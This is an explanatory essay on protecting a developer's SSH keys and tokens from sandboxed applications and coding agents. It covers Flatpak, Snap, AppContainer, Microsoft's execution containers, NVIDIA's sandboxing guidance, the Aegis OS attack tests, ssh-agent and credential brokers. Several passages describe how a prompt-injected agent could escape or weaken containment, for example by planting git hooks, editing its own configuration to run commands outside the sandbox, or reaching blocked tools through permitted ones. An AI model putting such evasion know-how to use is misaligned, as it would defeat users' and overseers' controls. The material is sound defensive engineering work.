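Early Flatpak applications drew their own file dialogs inside their own processes, so in a sandbox the dialog showed only the files inside it. Packagers granted these programs access to the whole home directory to make them usable, and the file-chooser portal was created to make such grants unnecessary. But an application benefits only if its code calls the portal. According to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, the widely used interface toolkits GTK3 and Qt5 call it without extra work by the application's developer. For other programs, somebody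 has to change the code, and Dunlap and colleagues point out that the person who packages a program for Flathub is often not its developer.

Packagers can therefore still request broad permissions, which the documentation for Flatseal, a program for editing them, calls "holes in the sandbox". `--filesystem=home` exposes Ana's home directory to the application, and `--filesystem=host` adds nearly all the other ordinary files on the computer. Inkscape, a popular drawing program, requested `host` at the time of Dunlap and colleagues' study, which prints its manifest. An application with either permission can open Ana's key without a dialog, because `.ssh` is visible to it again and the permission bits allow access. It can also write to her shell's startup file, and the next shell she opens will run whatever it wrote, outside the sandbox.

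A manifest can weaken the sandbox in other ways. Flatpak's list of useful options includes permission to talk to `org.freedesktop.secrets`, the service behind the GNOME Keyring. An application with this permission can request other programs' saved passwords, as Ana's game could in 2018.

Users also make holes in the sandbox. In *Flatpak office suites sensible filesystems permissions*, a thread on Fedora's forum, a user complains that two office suites could not open the Dropbox folder or any network share. The user gave both suites `host` access to make them work, but suspected that they should use portals instead. Flatpak advises using portals wherever possible, preferring read-only access, and granting particular folders, such as Downloads, if an application really needs part of the home directory. Ana can also tighten a packager's policy with `flatpak override`. To check the result, she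 can open a shell inside the sandbox and look around, as a reply in *Flatpaks having home filesystem access despite use of Flatseal to restrict access* suggests.

Snap, a rival system from the makers of Ubuntu, grants home access in a way that is better for developers. It relies on AppArmor, a kernel module that applies rules to file paths. Snap's `home` permission excludes files and folders whose names begin with a dot. A Snap with this permission can open Ana's documents, but it can't read `.ssh` or alter her startup files. Few people want to edit those files in an office suite, so the restriction rarely gets in the way. Most of Snap's protection disappears on distributions without AppArmor, such as Fedora.

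### AppContainer and the macOS App Sandbox

Ordinary Windows programs have no SID of their own, but AppContainer supplies one. Windows derives it from the application's package and puts it in the token, next to Ana's. The token also lists the permissions the application has declared, such as use of the internet. (Microsoft calls these declared permissions capabilities, but they are not references to particular objects.)

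When the application opens a file, Windows checks the file's access list in two ways. It compares the list with Ana and her groups, as usual, and it checks whether the list also admits the application through its own SID, one of its declared permissions, or a group that represents all packaged applications. Windows grants only the access that both checks allow. The list for Ana's key has entries for her, the system and the administrators. The first check succeeds because of her entry, but no entry applies to the application, so Windows denies access. Program files and shared libraries normally have an entry for the group of all packaged applications, because these applications couldn't start without it.

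An application in an AppContainer can open the user's documents through a file picker that runs in a separate process, much like Flatpak's portal, and can save that permission and reuse it later. But the developer decides whether to use an AppContainer, and Microsoft's store also accepts desktop programs that run with the user's full access.

The macOS App Sandbox also depends on the developer to turn it on, using an entitlement in the application's signature. Apple has required it for Mac App Store applications since 2012, but not for applications that developers distribute themselves. A sandboxed application starts with access to its own container and certain system files. When it needs a document, it calls the standard Open panel, which a separate process draws. When the user picks a file, macOS extends the sandbox to include it. Dragging a file onto the application has the same effect.

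The extension normally lasts until the application quits. To reopen yesterday's files, a text editor can ask macOS for a security-scoped bookmark, a saved record of the grant, and present it the next time it starts. If Ana picks a folder, the grant covers everything inside, which is convenient for a photo library. But if she picks her home directory, one click gives the application access to `.ssh`, without any mention of keys in the dialog.

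The following table shows what happens when an application tries to open the key and Ana has not selected it or its folder.

| How the application runs | Opening `id_ed25519` |
|---|---|
| Ordinary desktop program on Linux, Windows or macOS | succeeds |
| Flatpak with no file permissions | fails, because the file is not in its view |
| Flatpak with `home` or `host` | succeeds |
| Snap with `home`, where AppArmor is active | fails, because `.ssh` is a hidden folder |
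| Windows AppContainer | fails, because the access list does not admit the application |
| macOS App Sandbox | fails, because the file is outside the container |

### What packagers actually grant

The value of a sandbox depends on the policies people write for it. Dunlap and colleagues downloaded all 919 applications on Flathub and all 2,264 in the Snap Store in September 2020. They compared the two policies for each of the 283 applications that appeared in both, then looked again in July 2021.

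Among the 283 Flatpaks, 27.6% had write access to `host` and 14.1% to `home`, so 41.7% could have escaped the sandbox by editing a startup file. The other 58.3% had policies that prevented this. Critics had claimed that most Flatpaks could reach all the user's files, and the researchers say their data contradict this. That is fair, but about two in five of these popular programs could still have copied Ana's key without asking, because any application that can write to her whole home directory can also read the key.

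Snap did better, with 90.1% of the same applications inside a working sandbox. The other 9.9% used "classic" confinement, which, despite its name, does not confine the application and requires the store's approval. Both figures leave out some known weaknesses. The researchers did not count exposure through the older X11 window system, where one application can record what the user types in another, because the same application is safe under X11's successor, Wayland. They also did not count the ability of some Snaps to overwrite programs in the user's own `bin` folder.

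The trend was towards narrower access, and packagers were evidently trying to limit it. Over ten months, about 30% of the applications changed their policies, and about nine in ten of the permissions that packagers added were fine-grained. The Flatpak of Signal, a private messenger, went from having access to the whole home directory to having access to a few named folders.

The packages' permissions were also sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. The researchers tested applications whose Flatpak and Snap versions differed in whether they requested any access to files or the network. For files, they judged that 15 packages had access they didn't need and 17 lacked access they did need. Mr. Rescue, a fire-fighting game, had Snap's `home` permission but worked perfectly without it. NordPass, a password manager, had no file access as a Flatpak, so its import dialog showed only the sandbox.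 Missing permissions don't expose anything directly, but the researchers expect some frustrated users to look for an unconfined copy of the program. The true number of errors must be higher, because the method missed any that both packages shared.

These data are more than five years old, and Flathub has grown a good deal since, so the proportions may have changed. In 2020, an application with the `home` permission could give itself more access by rewriting the file where Flatpak stores the user's overrides. Newer versions of Flatpak require a separate permission to rewrite that file.

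### Most desktop software remains unconfined

Few desktop programs are confined, and if one unconfined program is enough to steal the key, confining the others may seem pointless. Privacy Guides' *Sandboxing Applications on Desktop Linux* (2022) observes that Linux desktops don't usually confine individual applications, whereas Android sandboxes every application the user installs. Dunlap and colleagues cite a survey of 170 Linux users in which only 21% regularly used Flatpak or Snap to install open-source applications. On Windows and macOS, the programs people download from a developer's website mostly run with the user's full access.

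Advocates of confinement reply that this is a result of how people distribute software, which can change. Ordinary people already accept phones that sandbox every application. Ubuntu made the Snap Store its default source of applications in April 2020, and several other distributions include Flatpak. When a toolkit adopts portals, every application that uses the toolkit can adopt them with little effort. Stores can also set conditions, as Apple does for its own store and Flathub does for the permissions a manifest may request.

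They can add that confinement helps one program at a time. If a malicious PDF takes over Ana's document viewer, a sandbox around the viewer helps even if her music player doesn't have one. This is a good reply when the attacker has to use whatever program opens the file, but it is weaker when the attacker can choose how to reach the user. Someone who wants to give Ana a malicious game will offer it as a plain download, which no store's rules cover. Only a system that confines programs by default, including those from unknown sources, would deal with that, and Windows, macOS and the usual Linux desktop don't do this.

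These sandboxes apply even less to the install script in Ana's terminal. Nobody packaged it as an application, so it has no manifest, no SID of its own and no entitlements. It never opens a file dialog, and it inherits its access from her shell. Flatpak could confine the whole terminal, but ssh and git also run there and need the key that the sandbox would hide.

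## The case for isolating only the agent

Ssh and git have to run where Ana's key is, but her coding agent does not. The narrowest form of confinement gives only the agent its own account, session or container and leaves her existing programs as they are. The argument for this is that the agent is much harder to predict than her other programs, because a model generates its commands while it runs. It is reasonable to confine the agent first, and doing so doesn't require rewriting the other programs.

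A system that isolates only the agent can also use the strongest barrier a desktop has, the one between accounts. If the agent has its own account, that barrier separates it from the user, as it does Ben. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as letting agents do useful work "without being granted the full authority of the user's session".

### A second account on Linux

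Ana can isolate her agent with tools that Linux has had for decades.

1. She creates an account called `ana-agent`, with UID 1002 and its own home directory. She keeps it out of the groups that can use sudo or Docker.
2. She creates a group called `shop` with both accounts in it, copies her project to `/srv/shop` and gives the copy to the group. She sets the directories to mode 2770. The last three digits give the owner and the group full access and everyone else none, and the 2 makes new files take the directory's group.
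3. She opens a shell as the new account with `sudo -iu ana-agent` and starts the agent there. The shell begins with a fresh environment, so her `GITHUB_TOKEN` does not come along.

Everything the agent starts now has UID 1002, including npm, the test runner and any install script. The kernel's ordinary checks give these results:

| What the agent's processes try | Result |
|---|---|
| Read and change source files in `/srv/shop` | succeeds, through the group's permission bits |
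| Read a file of test passwords in `/srv/shop` | succeeds, for the same reason |
| Read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | fails, because `.ssh` is closed to other accounts |
| Read a file in Ana's home directory with mode 0644 | fails only if the directories above it are closed to other accounts |
| Read the environment of Ana's terminal through `/proc` | fails, because the UIDs differ |
| Ask Ana's ssh-agent for a signature | fails, because the socket is hers |
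| Read shared programs and libraries | succeeds, because every account can |

One change has closed the routes through files, environment variables, memory and sockets, because they all depend on the UID. The fourth row needs attention because some Linux distributions have traditionally left home directories open to other accounts. If Ana's home directory is open, the agent can read any token that her tools saved with loose permissions.

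When the agent creates `src/tax.js`, the file belongs to the user `ana-agent` and the group `shop`, so Ana can read it. Whether she can edit it depends on the umask, a setting that removes permission bits from new files. A common default removes the group's write permission, so Ana's editor can't save her changes in place. She could still delete the file, because deletion depends on the directory's permissions. Both accounts need a umask of 002, which leaves the group's write permission on.

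Git refuses by default to work in a repository that belongs to another user, because a repository can contain hooks, scripts that git runs at certain moments. If both accounts shared one repository, a hijacked agent could add a hook that git would run with UID 1000 the next time Ana committed, and the hook could then read her key. Ana is safer if she treats `/srv/shop` as the agent's own clone and fetches its commits into a second copy in her home directory, since git doesn't copy hooks when it fetches. But it does copy committed test files and build scripts, and they run as Ana if she starts them from her own account.

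Pushing code to GitHub requires a credential, and the agent's account has none. The simplest arrangement is for Ana to review the commits and push them herself. If she wants the agent to push, she can create a key that works only for this repository and store it in the agent's home directory. A hijacked agent could then damage that repository but none of her others, and she could revoke the key without replacing her own. Copying her own token into the agent's account would undo much of the protection she gained by separating the accounts. With a broker, which uses a credential on the agent's behalf, she wouldn't need to store one in the agent's account.

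Isolating the agent takes some administration, and a developer who gets a permission wrong will probably be tempted to run the agent under her own account again. That is a good reason for the operating system or the agent's vendor to do the work.

### Separate accounts and containers on Windows

In late 2025, Microsoft introduced agent workspaces, an experimental feature that gives an agent a separate Windows account and session. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), published that November, announced policies that let a company's administrators switch workspaces on or off. It also described a registry of components that agents can use, such as MCP servers. The registry lists only components that are signed, declare the capabilities they need and can run under containment, for example as an "agent user". Developers can relax these checks for testing.

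An account of this kind can read whatever the access lists allow. If Ana gives the agent access to her Documents folder, it can read the tax return as well as the project. It cannot read `C:\Users\ana\.ssh`, because that folder's access list still includes only Ana, the system and the administrators.

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft previewed a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). It is a toolkit that developers build into their agents, and it became generally available on 7 October, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The French technology site Clubic lists four types of container.

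| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux | Running commands and generated code quickly |
| Session (Windows only) | A distinct account with its own desktop and clipboard | Long tasks, and operating applications |
| Linux (on Windows) | A container in the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Linux development tools |
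| Micro-VM (experimental) | A small virtual machine | The riskiest work |

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into the macOS kernel. Bubblewrap gives a Linux process its own view of the filesystem, much as Flatpak does. A session container is similar to Ana's arrangement with `ana-agent`, but adds a desktop so the agent can click on things without touching hers. Windows also offers Linux containers as a separate feature, and IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that companies can restrict which registries their container images come from.

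Microsoft argues for micro-VMs on the grounds that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. The overhead may be modest. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on the project, cites a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds and memory use of about 100 MB from the documentation for one of the experimental versions.

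### The policy file and its three modes

A developer writes an agent's permissions in a policy file, in the common text format JSON. The same format serves all three operating systems. Clubic gives the example of an agent that may work on a website's code without seeing the user's personal documents, or may read a server's configuration without changing it. Origin, in a technical analysis of the June preview, traced what happens next:

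1. The MXC program reads the file and takes the type of container from one of its fields.
2. It translates the rules on files, network and desktop access into whatever the chosen mechanism can enforce.
3. It runs the command inside the container and passes back the output.

The agent cannot change the policy from inside the process container. This matters because the container has no account of its own, so only the policy separates the agent's permissions from Ana's.

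It is hard to write a policy that is neither too loose nor too tight, since a test runner may need files its user doesn't know about. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Learning mode blocks the same things and also records each refusal in a report, so the developer can see what the agent was missing. Permissive mode allows and records the forbidden operations, though the system's other protections still apply. According to Clubic, only process containers on Windows produce these reports. Permissive mode is a tool for writing policies, and an agent left in it can read Ana's key if her own account can.

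The systems differ despite the common format. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, wanted to restrict an agent on macOS to certain internet hosts, but MXC's Seatbelt version rejects such rules. Microsoft's documentation suggests enforcing them in a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can check where it is going. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox, built on the same macOS mechanism, does accept a list of permitted domains. A broker could also add credentials at the proxy. Varlock, which sells such a broker, explains in *MXC (Windows)* that MXC doesn't supply credentials itself but can force web traffic through a local proxy.

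### Which agents use the containers

MXC protects users only once an agent's developer has built it in. By October, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and NVIDIA's OpenShell supported it, while support in Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast was still to come.

A tool can support sandboxing without turning it on by default. In June, users of Copilot's command-line version had to type `/sandbox enable` in a session to restrict the shell commands that Copilot started (GitHub, 2026). Sandboxing was still a setting in October, when IlSoftware.it told users of the Copilot application to select "Sandbox new sessions" for each project. A developer who never turns it on is no better protected than before June. Even with the setting on, the container protects the key only from what the vendor chose to run inside it.

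The features that would help a company tell Ana's actions from her agent's are also incomplete. Microsoft wrote in June that a session's activity would be attributed to the agent's own identity. In October, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), the central management policies and the identity controls that separate an employee's activity from an agent's were among the parts left for later.

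### Whether the containers are security boundaries

During the preview, Microsoft's documentation warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that the policies its toolkit generated were too permissive. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that the developers removed this warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release, without changing any of the containers' mechanisms. The paper still describes MXC as a guardrail against accidents that would not stop a determined attacker.

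Removing a warning is a much weaker step than promising to fix escapes, and Microsoft's May 2026 list of security boundaries predates MXC. But the list includes the separation between users, which session containers rely on, and AppContainer, which process containers rely on in Windows. An agent that broke either one would have found a flaw of the kind Microsoft commits to addressing. This is less certain for process containers, because Origin found that the preview sometimes used a newer mechanism called BaseContainer instead of AppContainer. Microsoft has no comparable control over Seatbelt, which belongs to Apple.

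A promise of this kind does not cover a careless policy. If the policy lets the agent read all of Ana's profile folder, the agent can read her key without escaping its isolation.

### Which limits come first

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks restrictions for developers who can't impose them all at once. The company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote it. The guidance deals mainly with prompt injection and treats mistakes a model makes without being attacked as the user's responsibility.

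The team calls three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the agent's workspace.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, with no option for the user to approve an exception.

The third covers files that define agent hooks and MCP servers. These hooks and servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the files can have its own commands run there later.

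NVIDIA recommends but does not require blocking *reads* outside the workspace, running the agent and everything it starts as a separate user, using a virtual machine, and keeping secrets out of the agent's environment. The middle group of Ana's precautions is therefore optional, and so is the one that most directly protects her key.

This order makes some sense, because a process that reads the key but cannot reach the network has nowhere to send it, and one that cannot write to Ana's startup files cannot use them to run again later. NVIDIA names `~/.ssh` as a major target and evidently relies on the network rule to keep its contents on the machine. But most developers will put GitHub on the list of known destinations, and the thieves behind the Nx compromise used GitHub to collect what they had stolen. If a command prints a key, the key also goes to the model's vendor with the rest of the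 output. The restriction on reading should therefore be mandatory for credentials too.

NVIDIA's suggestions for implementing the controls are stricter than its list of them. They start with a company-wide block on critical files that no user can override. The agent can then read and write in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and perform specific operations approved in advance, such as reading one named key in `~/.ssh`. Everything else is refused unless the user approves the individual case. Under this scheme, the agent can't read a developer's home directory outside the workspace without approval.

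The team also says the operating system should impose the limits, because an agent's harness can inspect a command before starting it but can't monitor what the command's child processes do. Attackers exploit this by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one. A kernel rule applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### A copy of the project and an approval at the end

The account, the container and NVIDIA's rules all let the agent change the project directly. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, an October preprint, proposes giving the agent a disposable copy and asking the user only when its changes are ready to go back. Despite the name, Aegis OS is a program that runs on macOS or Linux. A task goes through three stages:

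1. Aegis OS makes a copy-on-write clone of the project, in which unchanged files share disk space with the originals. On a Mac, cloning 1,000 files took about 6 milliseconds.
2. The agent edits, compiles and tests in the clone, inside a sandbox, without asking permission. Its network traffic passes through a proxy. Instead of Ana's GitHub token it has a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token only for requests to approved addresses.
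3. When the agent has finished, Aegis OS merges its changes into the real project, once Ana approves. She can approve all merges for an hour, but a change to a git hook, a build script or a similar file always needs a separate approval.

The last rule deals with the hook that a hijacked agent might leave for Ana to run. It doesn't cover ordinary source code, and Zhao acknowledges that poisoned code could still run with the developer's rights if nobody reads it first.

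Zhao tested the system with 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, and none succeeded on either platform. In the category closest to Ana's problem, a command tried to read credentials in ten places, including `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, `~/.npmrc` and a private key in an invented folder called `custom_vault`. When Zhao switched off the part that hides credentials, all ten attempts succeeded.

The two platforms hide credentials differently, and their protection differs more than the scores suggest. On Linux, Aegis OS replaces every home directory with an empty one and then adds back selected tools, so a key is hidden wherever Ana keeps it in her home directory. On macOS, the sandbox allows reading by default and blocks only a list of names. That list, which Zhao prints, includes `custom_vault`, so the Mac passed a test of an "unknown" location that its rules already named. A key in `~/keys/server.pem`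 would still be readable on the Mac, although the proxy might stop it from leaving over the network.

For comparison, Zhao built a sandbox modelled on those of Claude Code and Codex. It blocked `.ssh` and two other credential directories, but four of the ten files remained readable. According to their documentation, neither product hides even `.ssh` unless the user configures it to, so their default settings would probably have left more files readable.

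This is useful evidence that the parts of Aegis OS do what their designer intended. It is weaker evidence of protection against real attackers, because Zhao constructed the attacks to fit the system's own list of threats, and the unprotected computer in the comparison fails all 80 attacks by design. The first Linux tests were also misleading because a setup error hid the workspace itself, which made two categories of attack fail for the wrong reason. Zhao found, corrected and reported the error.

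The evidence on interruptions is more tentative. Zhao applied different permission rules to records of 52 real sessions containing 28,087 tool calls. Asking before every change would have interrupted 53.3% of the calls, compared with 1.1% under Aegis OS with time-limited approvals. The records come from one organisation and provide no evidence on whether people would read the remaining requests more carefully. The micro-VM version exists only as a specification and a configuration generator, so nobody has yet tested it against an attack.

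Aegis OS also depends on the agent using it. The harness runs outside the sandbox with Ana's rights, so she has to disable or intercept its built-in file and command tools to make all work go through Aegis OS. If she misses one, that tool has her full access. Running the entire harness as `ana-agent` avoids this problem because the kernel applies the same UID to every tool.

### The programs left outside

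The main objection is that isolating the agent protects Ana from only one program. The game still runs as Ana, and so does every package she installs from her own terminal. The victims of the Nx compromise would have lost their tokens even if they had confined their agents perfectly, because the install script itself took the tokens.

Isolation might have blocked the second part of that attack, in which the script used agents that were already installed and logged in to search for more files. If Ana's agent keeps its login in the home directory of `ana-agent`, malware running as Ana cannot use that login. A container that the agent's own settings switch on would help less, since the malware could start the agent without the container.

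Supporters reply that agents are easier to confine than older software because they are new. There may be nobody left to adapt a drawing program from 2005 to a sandbox, but an agent's vendor releases new versions constantly and has customers who are already nervous. Several vendors adopted MXC within four months of its preview, while confinement has spread slowly among ordinary desktop programs. An agent can also handle a refusal better than most software. When it gets "Permission denied", it can report what it needs and let Ana decide, whereas an old program might crash.

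The reply makes a convincing case that agents can work under isolation, but a weaker one that vendors will choose to isolate them. Copilot's sandbox was still optional in October, and some makers of desktop agents were encouraging Mac users to grant Full Disk Access, because an agent can do more for a user when it can reach more of her data. If customers favor more capable agents, vendors have a reason to keep asking for more access.

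The reply also doesn't help with the package Ana installs herself. Her protection grows as she hands installs to the agent, because an install script started by `ana-agent` cannot read her key. She could also run her own installs and tests in the second account. Nearly all the strangers' code on her machine would then run there, including code she had chosen herself, and her keys would stay in her first account.

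## The case for moving keys out of readable files

Running installs in a second account protects Ana's keys only if she does it every time. Another approach is to keep running programs in her usual account but move the keys out of readable files. If every program Ana runs can read her files, none of those files should contain a secret that stays valid for months. The game and the install script could still search her home directory, but they would find nothing that works on an attacker's machine.

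Moving keys out of readable files lets a program use a key without being able to copy it. A thief who copies Ana's private key can keep it for a year and log in from anywhere, even while her computer is off. A program that can only use the key has to send each request to the software or device that holds it, which can refuse the request, prompt Ana for approval or log it. Ana can also end the program's access without replacing the key on every server that accepts it.

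Digital signatures make this separation possible. If *k* is the private key, *K* the matching public key and *m* a message, the holder computes

*s* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

and anyone who has *K* can check that *s* belongs to *m*. The signature doesn't reveal *k*, and it is useless for any other message.

### An SSH login with ssh-agent

Suppose Ana has encrypted her key file with a passphrase and wants to log in to a server. The steps below combine descriptions from Bitwarden's *SSH Agent*, which documents the password manager's own version of the program, and the blog post *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets*.

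1. Ana runs `ssh-add` and types her passphrase. `ssh-add` decrypts the key and hands it to ssh-agent, which keeps it in memory.
2. She starts ssh. It agrees on algorithms with the server and compares the server's public key with the one it saved on an earlier visit, which would expose an impostor.
3. Ssh offers Ana's public key, and the server replies that it accepts this key.
4. Ssh finds the path of ssh-agent's socket in the environment variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, connects to it and asks for a signature on the login request. The request includes an identifier for this connection, so the signature cannot open another one.
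5. Ssh-agent computes the signature and returns it. Ssh passes it to the server, which checks it against the public key and lets Ana in.

The private key never crosses the socket. On Linux, Ana's other programs can't easily copy it from memory either, because ssh-agent blocks debugging by processes with the same UID.

Using ssh-agent doesn't protect a key if an unencrypted copy is still in `~/.ssh`, because a thief can just take the file. An encrypted copy is vulnerable too, because a hostile program could plant a fake `ssh-add` that records the passphrase. A key is safe from this attack only if nothing the user types can unlock a copy of it, as when a hardware device generates the key and never releases it.

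### Requests from Ana's other programs

Any process running as Ana can connect to ssh-agent's socket, and by default ssh-agent signs any request it receives for a key it holds. In a few seconds, the install script could log in to Ana's server and add the attacker's public key to the server's list of accepted keys. The attacker would then have lasting access without ever having had Ana's key, and stopping ssh-agent would not revoke that access.

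*Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends ssh-agent for coding agents but admits that it cannot keep out rogue processes running under the user's account. It suggests moving such processes to another account, or giving the coding agent a separate ssh-agent with limited keys. It also calls the arrangement a capability-based model. This overstates it, because any of Ana's programs can open the ssh-agent socket by its path. Her programs still have ambient authority, although they can now only request signatures, not read the key.

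As long as a hostile program keeps running on Ana's machine, an attacker on another machine can even use the key remotely. SSH's agent forwarding feature lets a remote server send signature requests back to the user's own ssh-agent, and malware can relay requests in the same way.

Misusing a key is still harder than stealing one, because the hostile program has to be running while ssh-agent has the key loaded, and it needs the address of a server to log in to. The Nx script would not have obtained a usable SSH key from a developer whose only SSH key was in a hardware device, though it would still have taken the developer's tokens.

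### Confirmation, expiry and touch

Several additions to ssh-agent limit what a program can do with access to the socket.

| Addition | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation for each signature | Silent use of the key | A request that Ana approves because she was expecting one |
| Expiry | Use after ssh-agent has dropped the key | Use before then |
| Hardware key that requires a touch | Copying the key, and signatures without a person present | A touch that approves the wrong request |
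| Prompt that identifies the requesting process | Direct requests from a program Ana doesn't recognise | Requests that a hostile program makes through ssh or git |

`ssh-add` has options for the first two. If Ana loads her key for one hour in the morning, a package she installs in the afternoon can't get a signature from ssh-agent. If she requires confirmation, ssh-agent opens a dialog before it signs. But the dialog is an ordinary window in Ana's session, and on the older X11 window system another program can fake the click.

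OpenSSH, the usual version of ssh, can use keys held in small USB security devices. By default, these devices sign only after somebody touches them, and no program can fake that touch. The file on Ana's disk then contains only a reference to the key, which is useless without the device. Most of these devices have a light but no screen, so they can't show Ana which request she is approving. A hostile script could wait until she pushes code and send its own request a moment earlier. Ana touches the device, the light flashes again for her real push, and she assumes the device missed her first touch.

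### Identifying the program that asks

A prompt would be more useful if it showed Ana which program requested the signature. Bitwarden treats every application on the machine as untrusted. Its agent lets any program list the public keys, but the user must approve each signature. The agent gets the process number at the other end of the socket from the operating system and shows Ana the name of that process. It could use the same number to look up the program's code signature, but for now it uses only the name.

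A process name is weak evidence of identity, because the game can call its own process `ssh`. On macOS and Windows, checking the code signature would catch this. But neither check helps if the game starts the real ssh, because the process at the socket is then genuine and Ana sees the same prompt as when she logs in herself. Tracing the request to the program that started ssh might reveal the game, if no process in between has already ended. Bitwarden also notes that the connecting process may be a short-lived child of the application the user has in mind.

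Naming the destination server in the prompt may be more informative than naming the program that made the request. According to Bitwarden, the login request contains the server's public key, so an agent could use that key to look up the server's name among those that ssh has saved. Ana would have good reason to refuse if she were pushing to GitHub and the prompt named her employer's production server.

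*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026), written for 1Password, another password manager, describes a stricter design for coding agents. A trusted application on the developer's machine checks the agent's code signature and publisher on every request before issuing it a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. 1Password's integration with Claude already checks the signature and has the user approve each request. But a signature identifies a program's publisher, and it stays the same after an agent obeys an injected instruction.

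Identifying the requester therefore stops programs that make their own requests, which includes much carelessly written malware. It is more effective if the requester is also confined. A game in a tight Flatpak sandbox can't start ssh outside the sandbox, so it has to make its own requests, and a broker can apply a rule to them.

### Keys protected by virtualization on Windows

The Data Protection API returns a decrypted secret to any program that runs as Ana and supplies the encrypted data. Windows can also keep a key where no ordinary program can read it. With virtualization-based security, a hypervisor (the software that normally runs virtual machines) divides memory into virtual trust levels. A small secure kernel runs at a higher level than ordinary Windows, including the main Windows kernel. A protected key stays at that higher level, where code uses it to perform the cryptographic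 operation and returns only the result.

Microsoft lists the separation between these levels as a security boundary, so code at a lower level must not be able to read or change what a higher level has marked as private. This is a stronger commitment than Microsoft makes for keys kept in the main kernel or in a process shielded from others by Protected Process Light. Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between an administrator and the main kernel as a boundary, and it doesn't commit to fixing bypasses of Protected Process Light.

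Microsoft's goal for protected keys is that even an attacker with administrator rights cannot export them in plain text. This goal does not include preventing their use. An attacker who runs programs as Ana can still have Windows sign with a key that her account may use, much as the install script can get a signature from ssh-agent.

The protection also doesn't apply to every secret on the computer. An application has to request it when creating a key, so it doesn't protect the `id_ed25519` already in Ana's profile. Credential Guard, which Microsoft added to the criteria in May 2026, protects the secrets that Windows itself uses to log people in to company networks. It should prevent attacks in which a thief uses a stolen password hash in place of the password, but it doesn't cover a GitHub token in an environment variable.

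### A one-hour token and a one-year token

Many of a developer's credentials cannot produce signatures. A GitHub token, for example, is a string that the client sends with each request. Anyone who has the string can use it, so once a program has received the token, the remaining option is to make it expire sooner.

A year has 8,760 hours. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a one-year token has about six months. More generally, if a token lasts for time *L* and the thief first uses it after a delay *d*, the chance that it still works is

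1 − *d*/*L* when *d* is less than *L*, and zero otherwise.

How much this helps depends on how quickly thieves use the keys they find. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured that speed by planting decoy keys in 300 software images on public registries, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round, the median time to first use of an Amazon cloud key was 51 seconds, and all of them had been used within 15 minutes. Bots tested the OpenAI keys early but then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the researchers published the last image, somebody emptied one account in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves had resold the keys in the meantime.

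The formula gives these chances for the delays in the study:

| Delay before first use | One-hour token still works | One-year token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 51 seconds | 98.6% | almost 100% |
| 15 minutes | 75% | almost 100% |
| 30 days | 0% | 91.8% |

A credential that expires after an hour gives little protection from an automated thief, but it stops anyone who stores credentials for later. The data on delays come from public registries, and malware on a desktop may behave differently, but the Nx attackers did return later to use stolen credentials. Narrow permissions also seem to help. None of the decoy AI keys with restricted permissions received a request that would have cost its owner money.

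The calculation assumes that the thief copies the token once and leaves. Malware that stays on Ana's machine can take each new token as it arrives. If it stays for a month, the attacker has access for that month and up to an hour more, compared with up to a year with the long-lived token. Her programs also need a way to get the next token. Often they use a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the client exchanges for new short-lived ones. If the refresh token is in a readable file, a thief can copy it and keep renewing his access.

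Culea would therefore give local agents no refresh tokens. The only durable key would stay in a security chip, such as the Secure Enclave on a Mac or the TPM on a Windows machine. Suppose Ana wants her agent to open a pull request. She authenticates, and the agent gets an access token that lasts about 15 minutes and allows it to open pull requests on one repository. To open one, the agent also needs a second token, which lasts about 60 seconds and covers only the action it has declared. If instructions on a web page then lead the agent to try to delete a branch, the service refuses because the agent has no token for that action. The access token identifies both Ana and the agent, so the service could record which of them acted. GitHub cannot do this when the agent uses Ana's own token.

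Culea calls the architecture aspirational and does not claim that anyone has built all of it. The architecture also leaves the same-user problem in place for short periods, because another of Ana's programs can still read a token from the agent's memory while the token is valid.

### Brokers that add the credential on the way out

If the agent runs in its own sandbox, it doesn't need to receive the token at all. A broker outside the sandbox can add the token to the agent's requests as they leave, as the proxy in Aegis OS does. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, also works this way. Suppose Ana's agent opens a pull request there with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. Docker's *Manage credentials* and Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* describe these steps:

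1. `gh` finds a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, where it expects the token, and sends a request that contains it.
2. The request passes through a proxy on Ana's own system, outside the virtual machine. The proxy checks whether the destination is one of the addresses listed for GitHub.
3. If it is, the proxy gets the real token. Ana can have it run `gh auth token`, a command that prints the token, or fetch the token from a password manager. By default it remembers the result for 55 minutes.
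4. The proxy writes the real token into the request's authentication header and forwards the request to GitHub.

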